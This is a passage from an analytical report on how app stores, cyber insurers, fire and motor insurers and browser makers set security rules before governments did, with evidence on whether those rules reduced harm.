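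Apple has repeatedly removed apps after outsiders complained. In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney demanded that Apple remove eight nudify apps and Google five (TechSpot, *San Francisco warns Apple and Google*, 2026). Apple then removed several (Pal, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*, 2026). In November Wired uncovered a network of more than 400 apps and websites that hid deepfake tools behind innocent features, and Apple removed 19 apps (AppleInsider, *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network*, 2026). Apple may be less passive than these cases suggest, because apps it finds and removes on its own rarely make the news.

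In October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked for comment, Apple tightened its App Store guidelines. *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026) describes two changes. Apps must now prevent and remove non-consensual intimate images, including those made with AI, and developers whose apps change purpose after review risk expulsion from Apple's developer programme. But Apple had already banned pornography and hidden features and threatened to expel developers who tricked its reviewers, so the nudify apps had exploited weak detection more than a gap in the rules.

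### Rules for apps that use AI

Many apps send what their users type or upload to an AI model run by another company. Apple's clause 5.1.2(i) requires developers to disclose when personal data goes to "third-party AI" and to get the user's explicit permission first. Apple does enforce this. In *iOS App Review*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer reproduces a rejection notice their app kept receiving. The reviewer wanted the app to explain what data it sent, identify the recipient and ask for permission.

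A reviewer can check for a permission screen in minutes, but checking what the AI company does with the data afterwards is much harder. Apple requires the developer's privacy policy to confirm that outside companies will protect the data equally well, but Apple is again relying on the developer's word.

Apps that generate other apps are a harder problem for the stores, because their users can make software that no reviewer has examined. Apple rejects apps made with a commercial template or app-generation service unless the business or person that provides the content submits them directly. This rule makes someone accountable for each app and reduces mass-produced clutter. The ban on downloaded code limits what a generator can do inside its own app.

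In March 2026 Apple blocked updates to Replit and Vibecode, two popular apps that write software from a user's description, unless their developers made changes. MacRumors' *App Store Review Guidelines* relays this from a report by The Information. Apple has a security reason for such a policy, since generated code could do something harmful after approval, and a commercial reason, since people who can make their own apps may buy fewer from the store. The blocked updates alone do not show which reason mattered more.

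An AI agent that writes and runs its own code would be hard to reconcile with the same ban. In May 2026, Apple was working on a plan to admit AI agent apps, according to a MacRumors headline reproduced by iphonewalle.netlify.app (2026).

### Grok and the treatment of large developers

In early 2026, users found that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would readily edit photographs to undress people, including minors. Three US senators urged Apple and Google to remove both Grok and X, Musk's social network, until he fixed the problem. According to iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff*, the senators cited Apple's ban on pornography and its right to refuse apps that are "just plain creepy".

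Apple said little in public, but its reply to the senators, which NBC News later obtained, shows that it had found both X and Grok in violation of its rules. It reviewed new versions and decided that X had largely fixed its problems but Grok had not. Apple rejected the Grok update and warned that it might remove the app, according to the extract in MacTech (2026). The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that Apple approved a second update. Google had not shared its own reply.

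Apple enforced its rules against a large developer, but it left Grok in the store while the violation continued. Rejecting an update puts limited pressure on a company whose existing app still works. Apple's guidelines already allowed it to remove an app without notice if people used it mainly for pornography or for objectifying real people. Grok is a general-purpose chatbot, so Apple could have argued that this clause did not apply. Apple said it approved the app because the developer had made changes.

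The evidence doesn't settle whether Apple spared Grok because of Musk's power. Apple also routinely lets small developers correct rejected apps. A test for favouritism would compare how long Apple tolerated Grok's violations with how long it tolerates equally serious ones in small apps, but Apple does not publish that information.

In June 2026 Apple wrote a similar procedure into its guidelines. If it finds prohibited content in an app, it will ask the developer to remove the content and submit a plan to improve. It may withdraw the app until the developer shows improvement, or immediately if the behaviour is egregious or repeated, according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026). The campaigner Sherman complains in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (2026) that both stores still carried Grok in December.

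On paper, Apple's rules against sexualised images pass the outsider test because they protect the people who appear in the pictures, many of whom have never used Grok and have no contract with its developer or with Apple. In practice, their protection depended on how firmly Apple chose to enforce the rules, and most of what it did stayed secret for months.

### How courts and governments have changed the stores

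Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020 over its commission and its ban on other payment methods. In 2021 a federal judge rejected most of Epic's antitrust claims and accepted security as a legitimate reason for Apple to control which apps people install. But she ordered Apple to let developers direct customers to other ways of paying. Apple did so but charged up to 27% on those purchases, and in April 2025 the judge held it in contempt. An appeals court upheld that finding in December 2025 but reopened the question of what Apple may charge. The rulings left app review intact, but Apple's guidelines now let apps in its US store link to outside payment pages.

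The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Apple to allow other app stores and direct downloads from developers' websites. Apple and the European Commission argued for years over the terms. According to Apple's announcement, quoted in *Archive for August 18, 2026* (2026), new terms resolved the dispute and give Apple a 5% commission on digital sales in apps from outside its store. Developers who leave the store avoid Apple's payment rules, but also its ban on pornography and its moderation requirements for user-generated content. Other stores can set stricter or looser content rules than Apple's.

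The Digital Services Act also requires Apple to assess the risks its store creates and explain how it reduces them, which it does in its *Third Report on Risk Assessment and Risk Mitigation Measures* (2025). Apple argues that the two European laws contradict each other, according to MacRumors' *Apple Calls Out EU for Contradictory App Store Rules* (2025). Europe's demands are in tension, since it wants Apple to police apps more carefully and also to give up some of its control over them.

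In March 2025 Utah became the first US state to pass a law requiring app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. Texas passed a similar law, but a federal judge blocked it on free-speech grounds in December 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect. Such laws would replace a customer's stated age with a verified one, but would not by themselves fix the false app ratings that the Tech Transparency Project found. A store that has verified that a customer is 13 can still offer an app that its developer has wrongly rated as suitable for that age.

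Governments can also use the stores for censorship. In 2025, Apple removed 2,045 apps because governments demanded it, including 1,213 at Russia's demand. Russia's total had been seven in 2022 and 171 in 2024, according to Meduza's *Apple removed 1,213 apps at Russia’s internet regulator’s request in 2025* (2026). Apple removes such apps only in the country that made the demand, but most iPhone owners there have no other app store.

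## What have cyber insurers demanded, and did losses fall?

Apple and Google can inspect an app before anyone installs it, but a cyber insurer takes on the risks of a whole company and never sees most of its computers. Cyber insurance pays part of what a company loses to an attack, such as the cost of restoring data, missed sales and claims from people whose details the attackers stole. A company that dislikes one insurer's demands can try another or go without cover, and going without cover is easier than going without card payments. *Insuring Cyberinsecurity* (Talesh, 2025) cites a US government figure that 45% of organisations bought some form of cyber cover in 2022.

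### How an insurer can change what its customers do

Cyber insurers begin to influence security through the application form. Its questions show applicants which precautions insurers expect, and the answers help the insurer judge the risk. The insurer can then offer a discount for good security or refuse to cover applicants who lack a particular safeguard.

During the policy, the insurer can scan the customer's network from the internet and warn of weak points. After an attack, it can provide lawyers, investigators and public relations advisers. Insurers negotiate these specialists' fees and compare their work across many claims, which a company with a single breach cannot do. An insurer can also refuse to pay if the customer gave false answers or broke a condition of the policy.

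Discounts are probably the weakest of these tools. Woods and Moore, in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, point out that most security measures cost far more than the premium they save. A sensible company would already have bought any measure that pays for itself, since it bears the losses the policy does not cover. They compare discounts for existing precautions to student discounts at a cinema, which do not persuade anyone to go to university.

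One counterargument is that a company's precautions also protect other companies, because attackers often use one victim's systems to reach another. An insurer with many customers would benefit from all of that protection, so it could afford to pay for more of it. Woods and Moore interviewed nine underwriters, who decide whom to insure and at what price, and none mentioned this idea.

### The first policies

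Technology firms and insurers began selling policies against hacking in 1998, according to *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* (Majuca, Yurcik and Kesan, 2006). The security company ICSA offered coverage of at most $20,000 per incident and $250,000 a year, as a kind of guarantee on its own services. A policy from the insurer Cigna and two technology firms offered $10 million in coverage, but customers also had to buy a security assessment and monitoring.

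Early cyber insurers checked applicants thoroughly. Some application forms had about 250 questions, and insurers followed them with physical inspections and technical scans. One policy from Lloyd's of London, an insurance marketplace, applied only if the customer kept its security at least as good as when the policy began. *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) recounts that the insurer AIG gave a 25% discount to customers whose security an outside association had audited and certified. Majuca and colleagues expected such checks to overcome moral hazard, the tendency of insured customers to take less care, but they studied contracts and insurers' procedures and did not measure how many attacks customers suffered.

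The prices were largely guesswork. Ty Sagalow of AIG recalled that his team estimated how often attacks would take a website offline, and for how long, by analogy with fires. He called the result "a complete guess". The policies were still profitable, since AIG reportedly sold $100 million of cover at a loss ratio of 11%, meaning claims cost 11 cents per dollar of premiums.

### Breach laws and the race to ask less

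By 2007 more than half of US states had breach-notification laws. Breaches led to lawsuits and fines, and large companies bought insurance against both. Before its 2013 breach, Target had bought $100 million of coverage from several insurers, and other insurers had refused to sell it more.

High profits attracted new insurers and created a "soft" market, in which insurers compete for customers with lower prices and broader cover. Woods and Wolff report that companies chose the insurers with the shortest questionnaires and the fewest required controls. An insurer that asked harder questions therefore risked losing business. Brokers, who arrange policies for companies, had little reason to push for stricter requirements because they earn a percentage of the premium, and broad cover with few conditions pays them more than a cheaper policy with many. The card networks avoided competing through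 looser requirements by agreeing on a shared security standard, PCI DSS, but Woods and Moore think insurers that did the same would probably break competition law.

*Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, by Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, is the main study of what insurers asked in these years. According to Woods and Moore, it covers 235 filings that insurers made with US regulators. The 44 application forms among them collected only "very rudimentary information" about applicants' technical systems, and 45% of the pricing formulas did not include security. Many insurers charged a flat rate based on expected losses, according to the study's abstract, which Schneier (2017) reproduces in *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies*. Policies did not change substantially between 2007 and 2017.

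Filings do not always show how an underwriter judges a particular customer. Woods and Moore's interviews, all with underwriters in the Lloyd's market, suggest that these judgements were also based on little information. Large clients often answered questions by phone instead of filling in the form, and some questions went unanswered. The underwriters gave discounts for good security overall, but could not say how much any single precaution was worth.

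### Insurers as "compliance managers"

In 2018 Talesh described insurers as "compliance managers" that helped businesses deal with data breaches and privacy law. For his 2025 book, he interviewed 70 people in and around the industry, attended eight conferences and bought access to a database of more than 90,000 incident records. He concluded that insurers' efforts to prevent attacks were largely symbolic.

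Insurers offered training, scans and password tools with their policies, but interviewees estimated that fewer than 10% of customers used them. Some customers feared that an insurer would use what it learned against them when they made a claim. Insurers rarely checked small and medium-sized applicants' answers until those companies made a claim. A former security chief told Talesh that his company had corrected its renewal form after finding that a colleague had answered "yes" to questions without knowing the facts. The new answers made the company look riskier, but the insurer lowered the premium and never asked about the change.

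Many of the interviews Talesh quotes date from 2019, when the market was still soft, so they are good evidence of how insurers behaved then but weaker evidence of what they have done since.

Customers did use the help that insurers offered after an attack. They typically called a lawyer known as a "breach coach", who brought in investigators and other specialists. This help can limit the damage, but *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes cases in which lawyers provided by insurers stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. That may reduce the insurer's payout, but the company then learns less about what caused the attack and how to prevent another.

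This conflict makes cyber insurance do worse on the outsider test, because the insurer gains from keeping victims' legal claims small. Woods and Moore also question whether so much of the money should go to lawyers and consultants instead of the people whose data was lost.

### Ransomware and the return of conditions

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. It became cyber insurers' largest source of losses from about 2018. Data-breach lawsuits had mainly affected large companies with sensitive records, but ransomware could stop a business of any size from working. Insurers paid for lost income, for recovery and sometimes for the ransom itself. Paying a ransom may be the cheapest option for one victim and its insurer, but it funds attacks on others.

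Insurers responded by raising prices and tightening conditions. Many began to require multi-factor authentication (MFA), in which users give a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so that a stolen password is not enough to log in. According to JD Supra (2022), more insurers required MFA after a ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline, the largest US oil pipeline, for several days in May 2021.

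Insurers also wanted companies to keep backups that attackers could not reach, and to test restoring their systems from them. A company that can recover from backups has less need to pay a ransom. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a 2023 report from the insurance broker, lists both precautions among 12 that insurers had made a minimum requirement. Another of the 12 is endpoint detection, which monitors laptops and servers for signs of an intruder. A security specialist told IT Brew that medium-sized and large applicants could expect at least 25 to 50 detailed questions, far fewer than on some forms 20 years earlier.

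The losses allowed insurers to be stricter. Woods argues in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* that buyers had sought out the insurers with the lowest standards until ransomware ended that pattern. When most insurers were losing money at once, a cautious one had less reason to fear losing customers to a laxer rival. But insurers still had little data on which precautions worked. One admitted rebuilding its approach to ransomware "from my understanding and not from real data".

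### What happened when an answer was false

International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, bought a cyber policy from the insurer Travelers that took effect on 4 April 2022. Its president had signed a statement in March about the company's use of multi-factor authentication, according to Insurance Journal (2022). Reed Smith (2022), a law firm, reported that the policy was worth $1 million and that the ransomware attack that followed in May was apparently the company's second in two years.

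After investigating the attack, Travelers alleged that ICS had used MFA only to protect its firewall, not a server or its other systems. In July it asked a federal court to rescind the policy, that is, to cancel it as though it had never existed. Lockton's *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully to cyber insurance application*, a note from another insurance broker, explains that an insurer can generally rescind a policy if it would not have accepted the customer had it known the truth. It can do so even if the customer gave the false answer by mistake, and even if that answer did not concern the weakness the attackers used.

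ICS conceded on 26 August, seven weeks after Travelers sued, and the two companies agreed that the policy was void "from its inception" and would cover no past, present or future claim by anyone. No court tested Travelers' allegations.

Travelers checked ICS's answers only after the attack, too late to protect ICS, though the check could still save Travelers money. A check in March could have led ICS to fix the problem or Travelers to refuse coverage. Rescission also hurts anyone with a claim against ICS over the attack, because they could no longer rely on the policy to pay it.

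The case may have made other companies answer more carefully. Such disputes had been rare. In 2019, Woods and Moore knew of only one case in which an insurer had refused to pay because of poor basic security. In that case, Columbia Casualty accused Cottage Health System of leaving factory settings and outdated software in place despite what it had said on its application. Woods and Moore supported refusing cover to careless companies, but warned that insurers could use such rules as an excuse not to pay. They wanted a regulator or consumer group to watch for this.

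### Do the required precautions work?

Marsh McLennan studied whether security precautions were linked to fewer incidents by matching companies' answers to its security questionnaire with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. It counted incidents reported to insurers even if the insurer paid nothing. For each precaution, it calculated a ratio comparing companies without it to companies with it. A ratio of 2 means that companies without the precaution were twice as likely to have an incident.

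| Precaution | Companies that had it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Software that automatically enforces secure settings ("hardening") | 96% | 5.58 |
| Central control of administrator rights on computers | 35% | 2.92 |
| Advanced endpoint security | 82% | 2.23 |
| A target of fixing high-severity flaws within seven days | 24% | 2.19 |
| Phishing tests for staff at least once a year | 89% | 1.76 |

These results show only a correlation between precautions and lower risk, although Marsh McLennan (2023) announced them as a "direct link". The hardening figure compares the 96% of companies that used hardening with the 4% that didn't. Those 4% probably neglect other precautions too, and the study looked at each precaution separately, so much of the difference could come from general carelessness rather than from hardening itself.

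The MFA results have the same problem in reverse. Companies that required MFA for all administrator accounts had slightly more incidents than those that did not, with a ratio of 0.85. MFA is unlikely to attract attackers, so this result probably reflects chance or other differences between the companies. Companies that criminals target more often, for example, may be more likely to adopt MFA. Marsh McLennan found a benefit only for companies that used MFA for remote logins, administrator accounts and sensitive data, with a ratio of 1.44. The study covered only precautions that make successful attacks less frequent, not those that make them less costly, such as tested backups.

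The companies supplied the answers themselves, and the ICS case shows how a signed answer can mislead. A later Marsh McLennan analysis, reported by TechIntelPro, looked more closely at how well companies used their precautions. It found that breaches were 9% less likely with phishing-resistant MFA than with standard MFA. The difference is modest and, again, only a correlation.

Direct warnings from insurers offer somewhat better evidence, because the insurer prompts the change. Woods and Wolff cite a technology-based insurer that warned customers about weaknesses ransomware gangs were exploiting and reported a 65% drop in ransomware claims between April and September 2020. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the drop the warnings caused. An insurer could find out by warning a random half of its affected customers first and comparing the two halves' claims over the following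 weeks.

### Did losses fall?

Woods and Wolff collected loss ratios for the largest US cyber insurers from regulators' reports. The typical ratio rose from about a quarter in 2018 to about three quarters in 2021, then fell to about half in 2022. Ratios varied widely between insurers.

| Insurer | 2018 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | 36% | 101% | 131% | 48% |
| Chubb | 29% | 61% | 77% | 54% |
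| Travelers | 23% | 86% | 73% | 35% |
| Fairfax Financial | 23% | 56% | 52% | 54% |
| Liberty Mutual | 63% | 23% | 30% | 95% |

A loss ratio can fall because claims go down or because premiums go up. Multiplying each insurer's premiums by its loss ratio gives a rough estimate of its claims. For the 13 insurers with figures for both years, premiums rose by 34% between 2021 and 2022, from $3.16 billion to $4.23 billion. Their estimated claims rose from about $2.1 billion to $2.2 billion. On this estimate, total losses did not fall, and the insurers' finances improved because they collected more in premiums.

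Losses per customer may still have fallen, since some of the extra premiums probably came from new customers. Even if they did, the new conditions might not be the reason. Woods and Wolff think it is too early to say whether better security incentives or outside events caused the improvement. They suggest, for example, that the war in Ukraine may have disrupted ransomware gangs.

Trout reports that cyber insurance is now profitable and its loss ratios are well controlled. He takes this as evidence that a company's size and industry predict its losses well. But an insurer can set premiums by size and industry without making any customer safer, so its profits are weak evidence of whether its conditions work. None of these studies compares insured companies with uninsured ones, as the harm test requires.

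### Fast enough, but unable to check?

CSIS calls insurance "the only regulator that operated at the speed of the technology" and says insurers' questionnaires became the standard security checklist for companies in the 2010s. Insurers did require multi-factor authentication across many industries without waiting for a law, which supports part of this argument.

But "only" is too strong, because PCI DSS already bound companies that took cards, and state breach laws gave many companies a reason to buy insurance. Many insurers also tightened their conditions only after two years of heavy ransomware losses. The questionnaires of the 2010s probably had little influence, since Romanosky and colleagues found that many insurers ignored the answers when they set prices.

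CSIS's other claim is that insurers never built a way to verify customers' answers. This fits the evidence up to about 2020 better than the praise for insurers' speed does. Since then, Trout points out, insurers have begun to scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed to require MFA and endpoint detection. The claim is now too absolute, although an external scan cannot show whether a company has tested its backups or protected every administrator account.

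Insurers can learn more about customers' security by working with the cloud companies that run their systems. Google and Microsoft, for example, can check whether a customer has turned on MFA. These arrangements have been limited, and Google's was at first open only to US customers with annual revenue between $500 million and $5 billion. Many insurers that receive this kind of data still ask customers to complete questionnaires. Woods and Wolff suggest this is because questionnaires can cover management practices that software cannot detect, and because a signed statement is useful evidence if the insurer later disputes a claim.

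## What lets private rules come before public ones?

Card networks, app stores and cyber insurers all set requirements for other companies before legislatures wrote comparable ones, but for different reasons. Card fraud cost Visa's member banks money, whereas Apple lost little when an app cheated a customer. Insurers chose to cover their customers' losses and could raise prices when they misjudged those losses.

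| | Card data security | App store review | Cyber insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bore the loss | Card-issuing banks and merchants | Mainly users, and people shown in fake images | Insured companies, their insurers, and people whose data thieves took |
| Law already in place | Caps on cardholders' liability (1970 and 1978) | General laws on fraud and consumer protection | Little in 1998, when policies began; breach-notification laws from 2003 |
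| Lever | Fines passed down through banks; loss of card payments | Rejection or removal of an app | Price, refusal of cover, rescission |
| How the rule-maker checked | Audits, questionnaires, remote scans | Software scans and human review before release | Questionnaires, later external scans; investigation after a claim |
| Time until law followed | 6 years, to Minnesota's 2007 statute | 14 years, to the EU's platform laws of 2022 | No law has adopted the insurers' conditions as a set |
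| Effect on harm | Chips cut counterfeit fraud in shops, but remote fraud rose; effect on breaches unknown | Probably less malware than outside the stores; no independent measure | Insurers' finances improved in 2022, but total claims did not fall |

The waiting time for Visa starts in June 2001, when it made its programme mandatory, and the one for Apple starts in July 2008, when it opened the App Store. The entries on harm have the weakest evidence, because none of it compares similar companies or users with and without the rules.

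### Did the private rules really come first?

In payments, Congress settled the most important question, who bears the cost of fraud, 30 years before Visa introduced its security programme. It capped cardholders' losses, which left nearly all the cost to banks and merchants and gave them a reason to prevent fraud. ISO also adopted a general code of practice for information security in December 2000, six months before Visa's programme became mandatory. That code was voluntary, and the card networks' main innovation was to make shops comply with security rules.

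Cyber insurers have a better claim to being early, since they were inspecting customers' security five years before California's breach-notification law took effect. But such laws later created much of the demand for cyber insurance. CSIS also lists two federal security rules from 2003 that it describes as narrow, one for health data and one for financial firms. New York's financial regulator required multi-factor authentication, the safeguard for which insurers get the most credit, about three years before most cyber insurers did. Its requirement applied from March 2018 to remote access to the networks of banks and insurers. Cyber insurers then extended the requirement to factories, hospitals and other businesses that the regulator did not supervise.

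Workplace insurance followed a similar course. Trout recounts that laws of the 1910s made US employers liable for injuries to their workers, and that insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories to work out how to prevent them. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, but factories were also modernising, so insurers probably deserve only part of the credit.

The app stores fit this pattern poorly. No statute made Apple pay for a fraudulent app, and a 1996 US law shields online platforms from much of the liability for material that others supply. Apple reviewed apps anyway, to protect the iPhone's reputation and its own income. Legislators have sometimes acted first on particular subjects, though. In May 2025, Congress made it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-made ones. Apple added a specific clause on them 17 months later.

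Even where no specific law exists, companies usually write rules with the law in mind. Mueller and Yoo argue that firms adopt demanding voluntary standards partly because regulators might otherwise step in, and partly because general laws on negligence and discrimination already apply to them. They concede that a standard may struggle if it costs a company money without an immediate benefit, citing standards against algorithmic bias as an example.

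### Fire and motor insurers

In the 1890s, sprinkler installers within 100 miles of Boston were using nine different standards, according to the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA). Insurance executives helped to found the NFPA to settle on a single standard. The National Electrical Code followed in 1897, and all 50 states have since adopted it. Fire insurers had a stronger reason to act than any single property owner because, as Trout points out, a fire-resistant house also protects the neighbouring houses they insure.

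Insurers were slower to deal with escape from burning buildings. The NFPA's code on exits came only after the Triangle Shirtwaist factory fire killed 146 workers in New York in 1911. Sprinklers protect both lives and buildings, but exits do little to reduce property damage claims. The timing fits the idea that private rule-makers start with the losses they pay for, although one example cannot prove it.

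The codes still needed governments to make them law. CSIS reports that insurers encourage this by grading how strictly each community enforces its codes and basing prices on the grades. Despite this pressure, the NFPA found that nearly a third of states had skipped at least one update of the electrical code in ten years, and that many had removed safety requirements from it.

With cars, public rules came first. Massachusetts made drivers carry liability insurance in 1927, federal vehicle safety standards took effect in 1968, and the government began publishing crash-test ratings in 1978. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, started its own ratings only in 1995.

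Motor insurers paid for crashes and had excellent data on them, but their contracts were with drivers, so they could not give carmakers orders. According to *Who we are*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), insurers and other campaigners lobbied for compulsory airbags for decades, and the insurers won a Supreme Court case during that campaign. IIHS influences carmakers by publishing ratings that buyers consult. About half of vehicles earned one of the two lowest ratings when its first test began, but virtually all have earned the highest since the 2013 model year.

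*Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) estimates that these improvements saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. The three IIHS researchers compared death rates in vehicles rated "good" with those in lower-rated vehicles, then calculated how many more people would have died if the share of good vehicles had stayed where it was when each test began. Insurers contributed $600 million to IIHS over those years, according to IIHS (2026), so the programme would be good value even if it had saved far fewer lives.

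The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because the method credits IIHS with every later rise in good ratings, and carmakers would have made some improvements anyway. The researchers reduced this problem by comparing only vehicles with frontal airbags and, for later model years, side airbags and electronic stability control. The insurers' ratings also added to existing public rules. The researchers cite a government estimate that half a century of vehicle safety improvements, most of them credited to federal standards, saved 40,348 lives in 2019.

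### Browser makers and the certificates behind websites

When someone opens their bank's website, the browser checks the site's certificate, a digital document confirming that the connection leads to the real address. A company called a certificate authority issues it. *OpenID for European Digital Identity* (2026) points out that users can hardly judge which of the many authorities to trust, so browser makers keep a list of trusted ones. If a site's authority is not on the list, the browser shows a warning that drives visitors away. This gives browser makers control over the authorities, because websites have almost no reason to buy certificates that browsers reject.

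Browser makers and certificate authorities write common rules together in the CA/Browser Forum. *Web PKI* (Delignat-Lavaud, Abadi and colleagues, 2017) dates the forum's first rules for all website certificates to 2011. The rules applied to certificates issued after 1 July 2012.

The browser makers' power became clear in 2011, after attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued themselves certificates for Google and other sites. With these they could impersonate the sites and read people's email. Most of the victims were in Iran. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) announced a permanent ban on DigiNotar. DigiNotar had discovered some of the false certificates six weeks earlier but hadn't told Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, even though one was for a Mozilla site. Microsoft also removed DigiNotar from Windows' trusted list, according to US-CERT's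 *Fraudulent DigiNotar SSL Certificate* (2011).

A Dutch regulator, OPTA, already oversaw part of DigiNotar's business. It had accredited the company for "qualified" certificates, which people use to sign documents and which faced much stricter rules than website certificates (Frantzen, 2011, *DigiNotar looses their accreditation for qualified certificates*). OPTA ended DigiNotar's registration on 14 September, about two weeks after the browser makers acted (OPTA, 2011, *Besluit beëindiging registratie certificatiedienstverlener*). The Dutch government had meanwhile vouched for the certificates DigiNotar issued for government sites, which persuaded Mozilla to keep trusting them. After an audit, the government withdrew that assurance, and Mozilla then blocked those certificates too.

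Browser makers find it harder to punish a large certificate authority, because a ban also breaks its customers' websites. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, notes in *Operation Black Tulip* that a similar attack in March 2011 hit Comodo, which had roughly a quarter of the world market. Mozilla kept Comodo on its list, saying that Comodo had detected, contained and reported the problem at once. That is a good reason for leniency, but Comodo's size would have made a ban very disruptive in any case.

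Symantec, another large authority, got time to adjust. In January 2017 a public post drew attention to certificates that Symantec had issued in breach of the common rules. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out a gradual withdrawal of trust that ended in October 2018, 21 months after the post. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert. Google has since used the same power more gently. After Google lost confidence in the authorities Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, its *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) announced that Chrome would reject only those of their certificates issued after 31 July 2025, so existing customers had time to switch.

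Certificates also became more accurate. *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues) found errors in 12.4% of certificates issued in 2012 and 0.02% in 2017. Much of the improvement came from a few large authorities, especially Let's Encrypt, which issued 13 faulty certificates out of 37 million. But its growth doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the number of faulty certificates also fell, from about 287,000 to 23,000 a year, while the total issued rose more than fortyfold. Many small authorities remained careless, and nearly half of all issuing organisations made errors in at least 10% of their certificates.

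Most of these errors are technical faults that would not help a criminal. The most serious failure is an authority not checking who controls a website, and software cannot detect that from the certificate. The browser rules clearly improved compliance, but their effect on impersonation is less certain.

The EU's revised digital identity law of 2024 later restricted the browser makers' discretion by requiring browsers to recognise certificates from government-approved providers. Critics objected that this would override the browser makers' security expertise, as *OpenID for European Digital Identity* recounts, and an amendment was meant to preserve the browser makers' freedom to protect the web.

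### Four conditions that recur

Private bodies can set binding rules only if they have a control point. Browser makers had one. Motor insurers lacked one, so they needed publicity and legislation to influence carmakers. Cyber insurers had only a weak control point in the soft market of the 2010s.

The owner of the control point must also lose something when others are careless. Visa's member banks owned it when it wrote its first security rules, so the banks' fraud losses fell on its owners. Google and Mozilla didn't have to pay for DigiNotar's failure, but the attackers had targeted the two companies' sites and users. Apple's incentives are more mixed. An app that crashes phones embarrasses Apple immediately, but a subscription scam can earn it money until someone exposes it. Apple earned commission on the scam apps that the Washington Post found in 2021.

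Rules are easier to make when harm is frequent and measurable. Banks record card fraud every day, so a network can see whether a new rule is working. By contrast, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it, and the US government had to support the market. Trout gives a counterexample from nuclear power, where insurers were able to assess a rare danger by studying it closely. By the 1970s, they had estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right, while a government report had estimated one per 20,000. But the nuclear insurers worked alongside a public regulator, and the law required reactor operators to have financial cover.

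Finally, checking must cost less than the losses it prevents. Suppose a security audit costs $10,000 and a breach would cost $1 million. The audit pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a breach that year by more than one percentage point. For a small shop where a breach would cost $50,000, the same audit would have to lower the chance by more than 20 points. This helps explain why card networks send auditors to large merchants and questionnaires to small ones. The networks can demand more checking than this calculation justifies, because merchants pay for it.

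Browser makers can check compliance with their rules much more easily than insurers and card networks can. Since 2013 Google has promoted public logs of certificates that anyone can search, and Kumar and colleagues wrote software that tests 327,000 certificates an hour on one processor core. Insurers and card networks have no comparable tool for much of what they require.

### Why nobody fixed the cameras

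In 2016 a malicious program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers. It got in by trying about 60 factory-set usernames and passwords that owners had never changed. That October, attackers used such devices to flood Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Netflix and other large sites unreachable for hours.

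Private companies could have prevented much of this. A few large retailers sold many of the devices and could have refused any that shared a default password, which was easy to check. The harm was also measurable, since Dyn and its customers knew exactly when their services failed. But the losses did not fall on anyone with the power to set rules. The retailers and manufacturers bore none of the attack's costs, and neither did the cameras' owners, who seldom noticed anything wrong.

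Governments wrote the binding security rules for internet-connected devices, but they were slow and have not solved the problem. California passed a law in 2018 that pushed manufacturers to give each device its own password or make the owner choose one. Britain published a voluntary code the same year, and the European standards body ETSI adopted a formal standard in 2020. Britain banned shared default passwords from April 2024. Most duties under a broader EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, apply only from December 2027. These laws don't fix old devices that people keep using, and hijacked devices were still launching record-sized attacks in 2025.

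### The trouble with famous successes

People who argue for private rule-making tend to cite the same cases, in which insurers became involved and something improved. CSIS relies on fire, motor and cyber insurance, and Trout adds electrical equipment and nuclear power. Dangers that no company tackled are seldom cited, because they left no rulebook or anniversary report. Card security and app review are biased examples too, since they are well known because powerful companies took charge.

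Such a list cannot show how often private companies act before governments do, but it does prove that they sometimes can. It can also show that a condition is not essential. Nuclear insurance, for instance, shows that insurers can manage a risk even when accidents are rare. But successes alone cannot show that any set of conditions is enough, because forgotten failures may have met the same conditions. The failure with connected cameras shows that a possible control point and a cheap check are not enough when the losses fall on strangers.

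Changes within a single industry are also more informative than a list of who set rules first. Cyber insurers had the same legal powers and much the same customers in 2015 as in 2021, but most became strict only after ransomware had caused them heavy losses. This is good evidence that losses help prompt stricter rules, although the insurers' technology had also improved by then.

A fairer test would start from harms instead of rules. A researcher could list the main computer security problems of 2000, including unsolved ones, and record who first imposed a binding rule on each. The test would then cover shared default passwords as well as stolen card numbers.

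## What have payment networks decided about AI agents?

Visa added requirements for AI agents to its rulebook in April 2026, about seven months before the European Commission proposed the first law written for such agents. Mastercard and American Express have relied mainly on new products and promises.

### Why an agent is neither the buyer nor the shop

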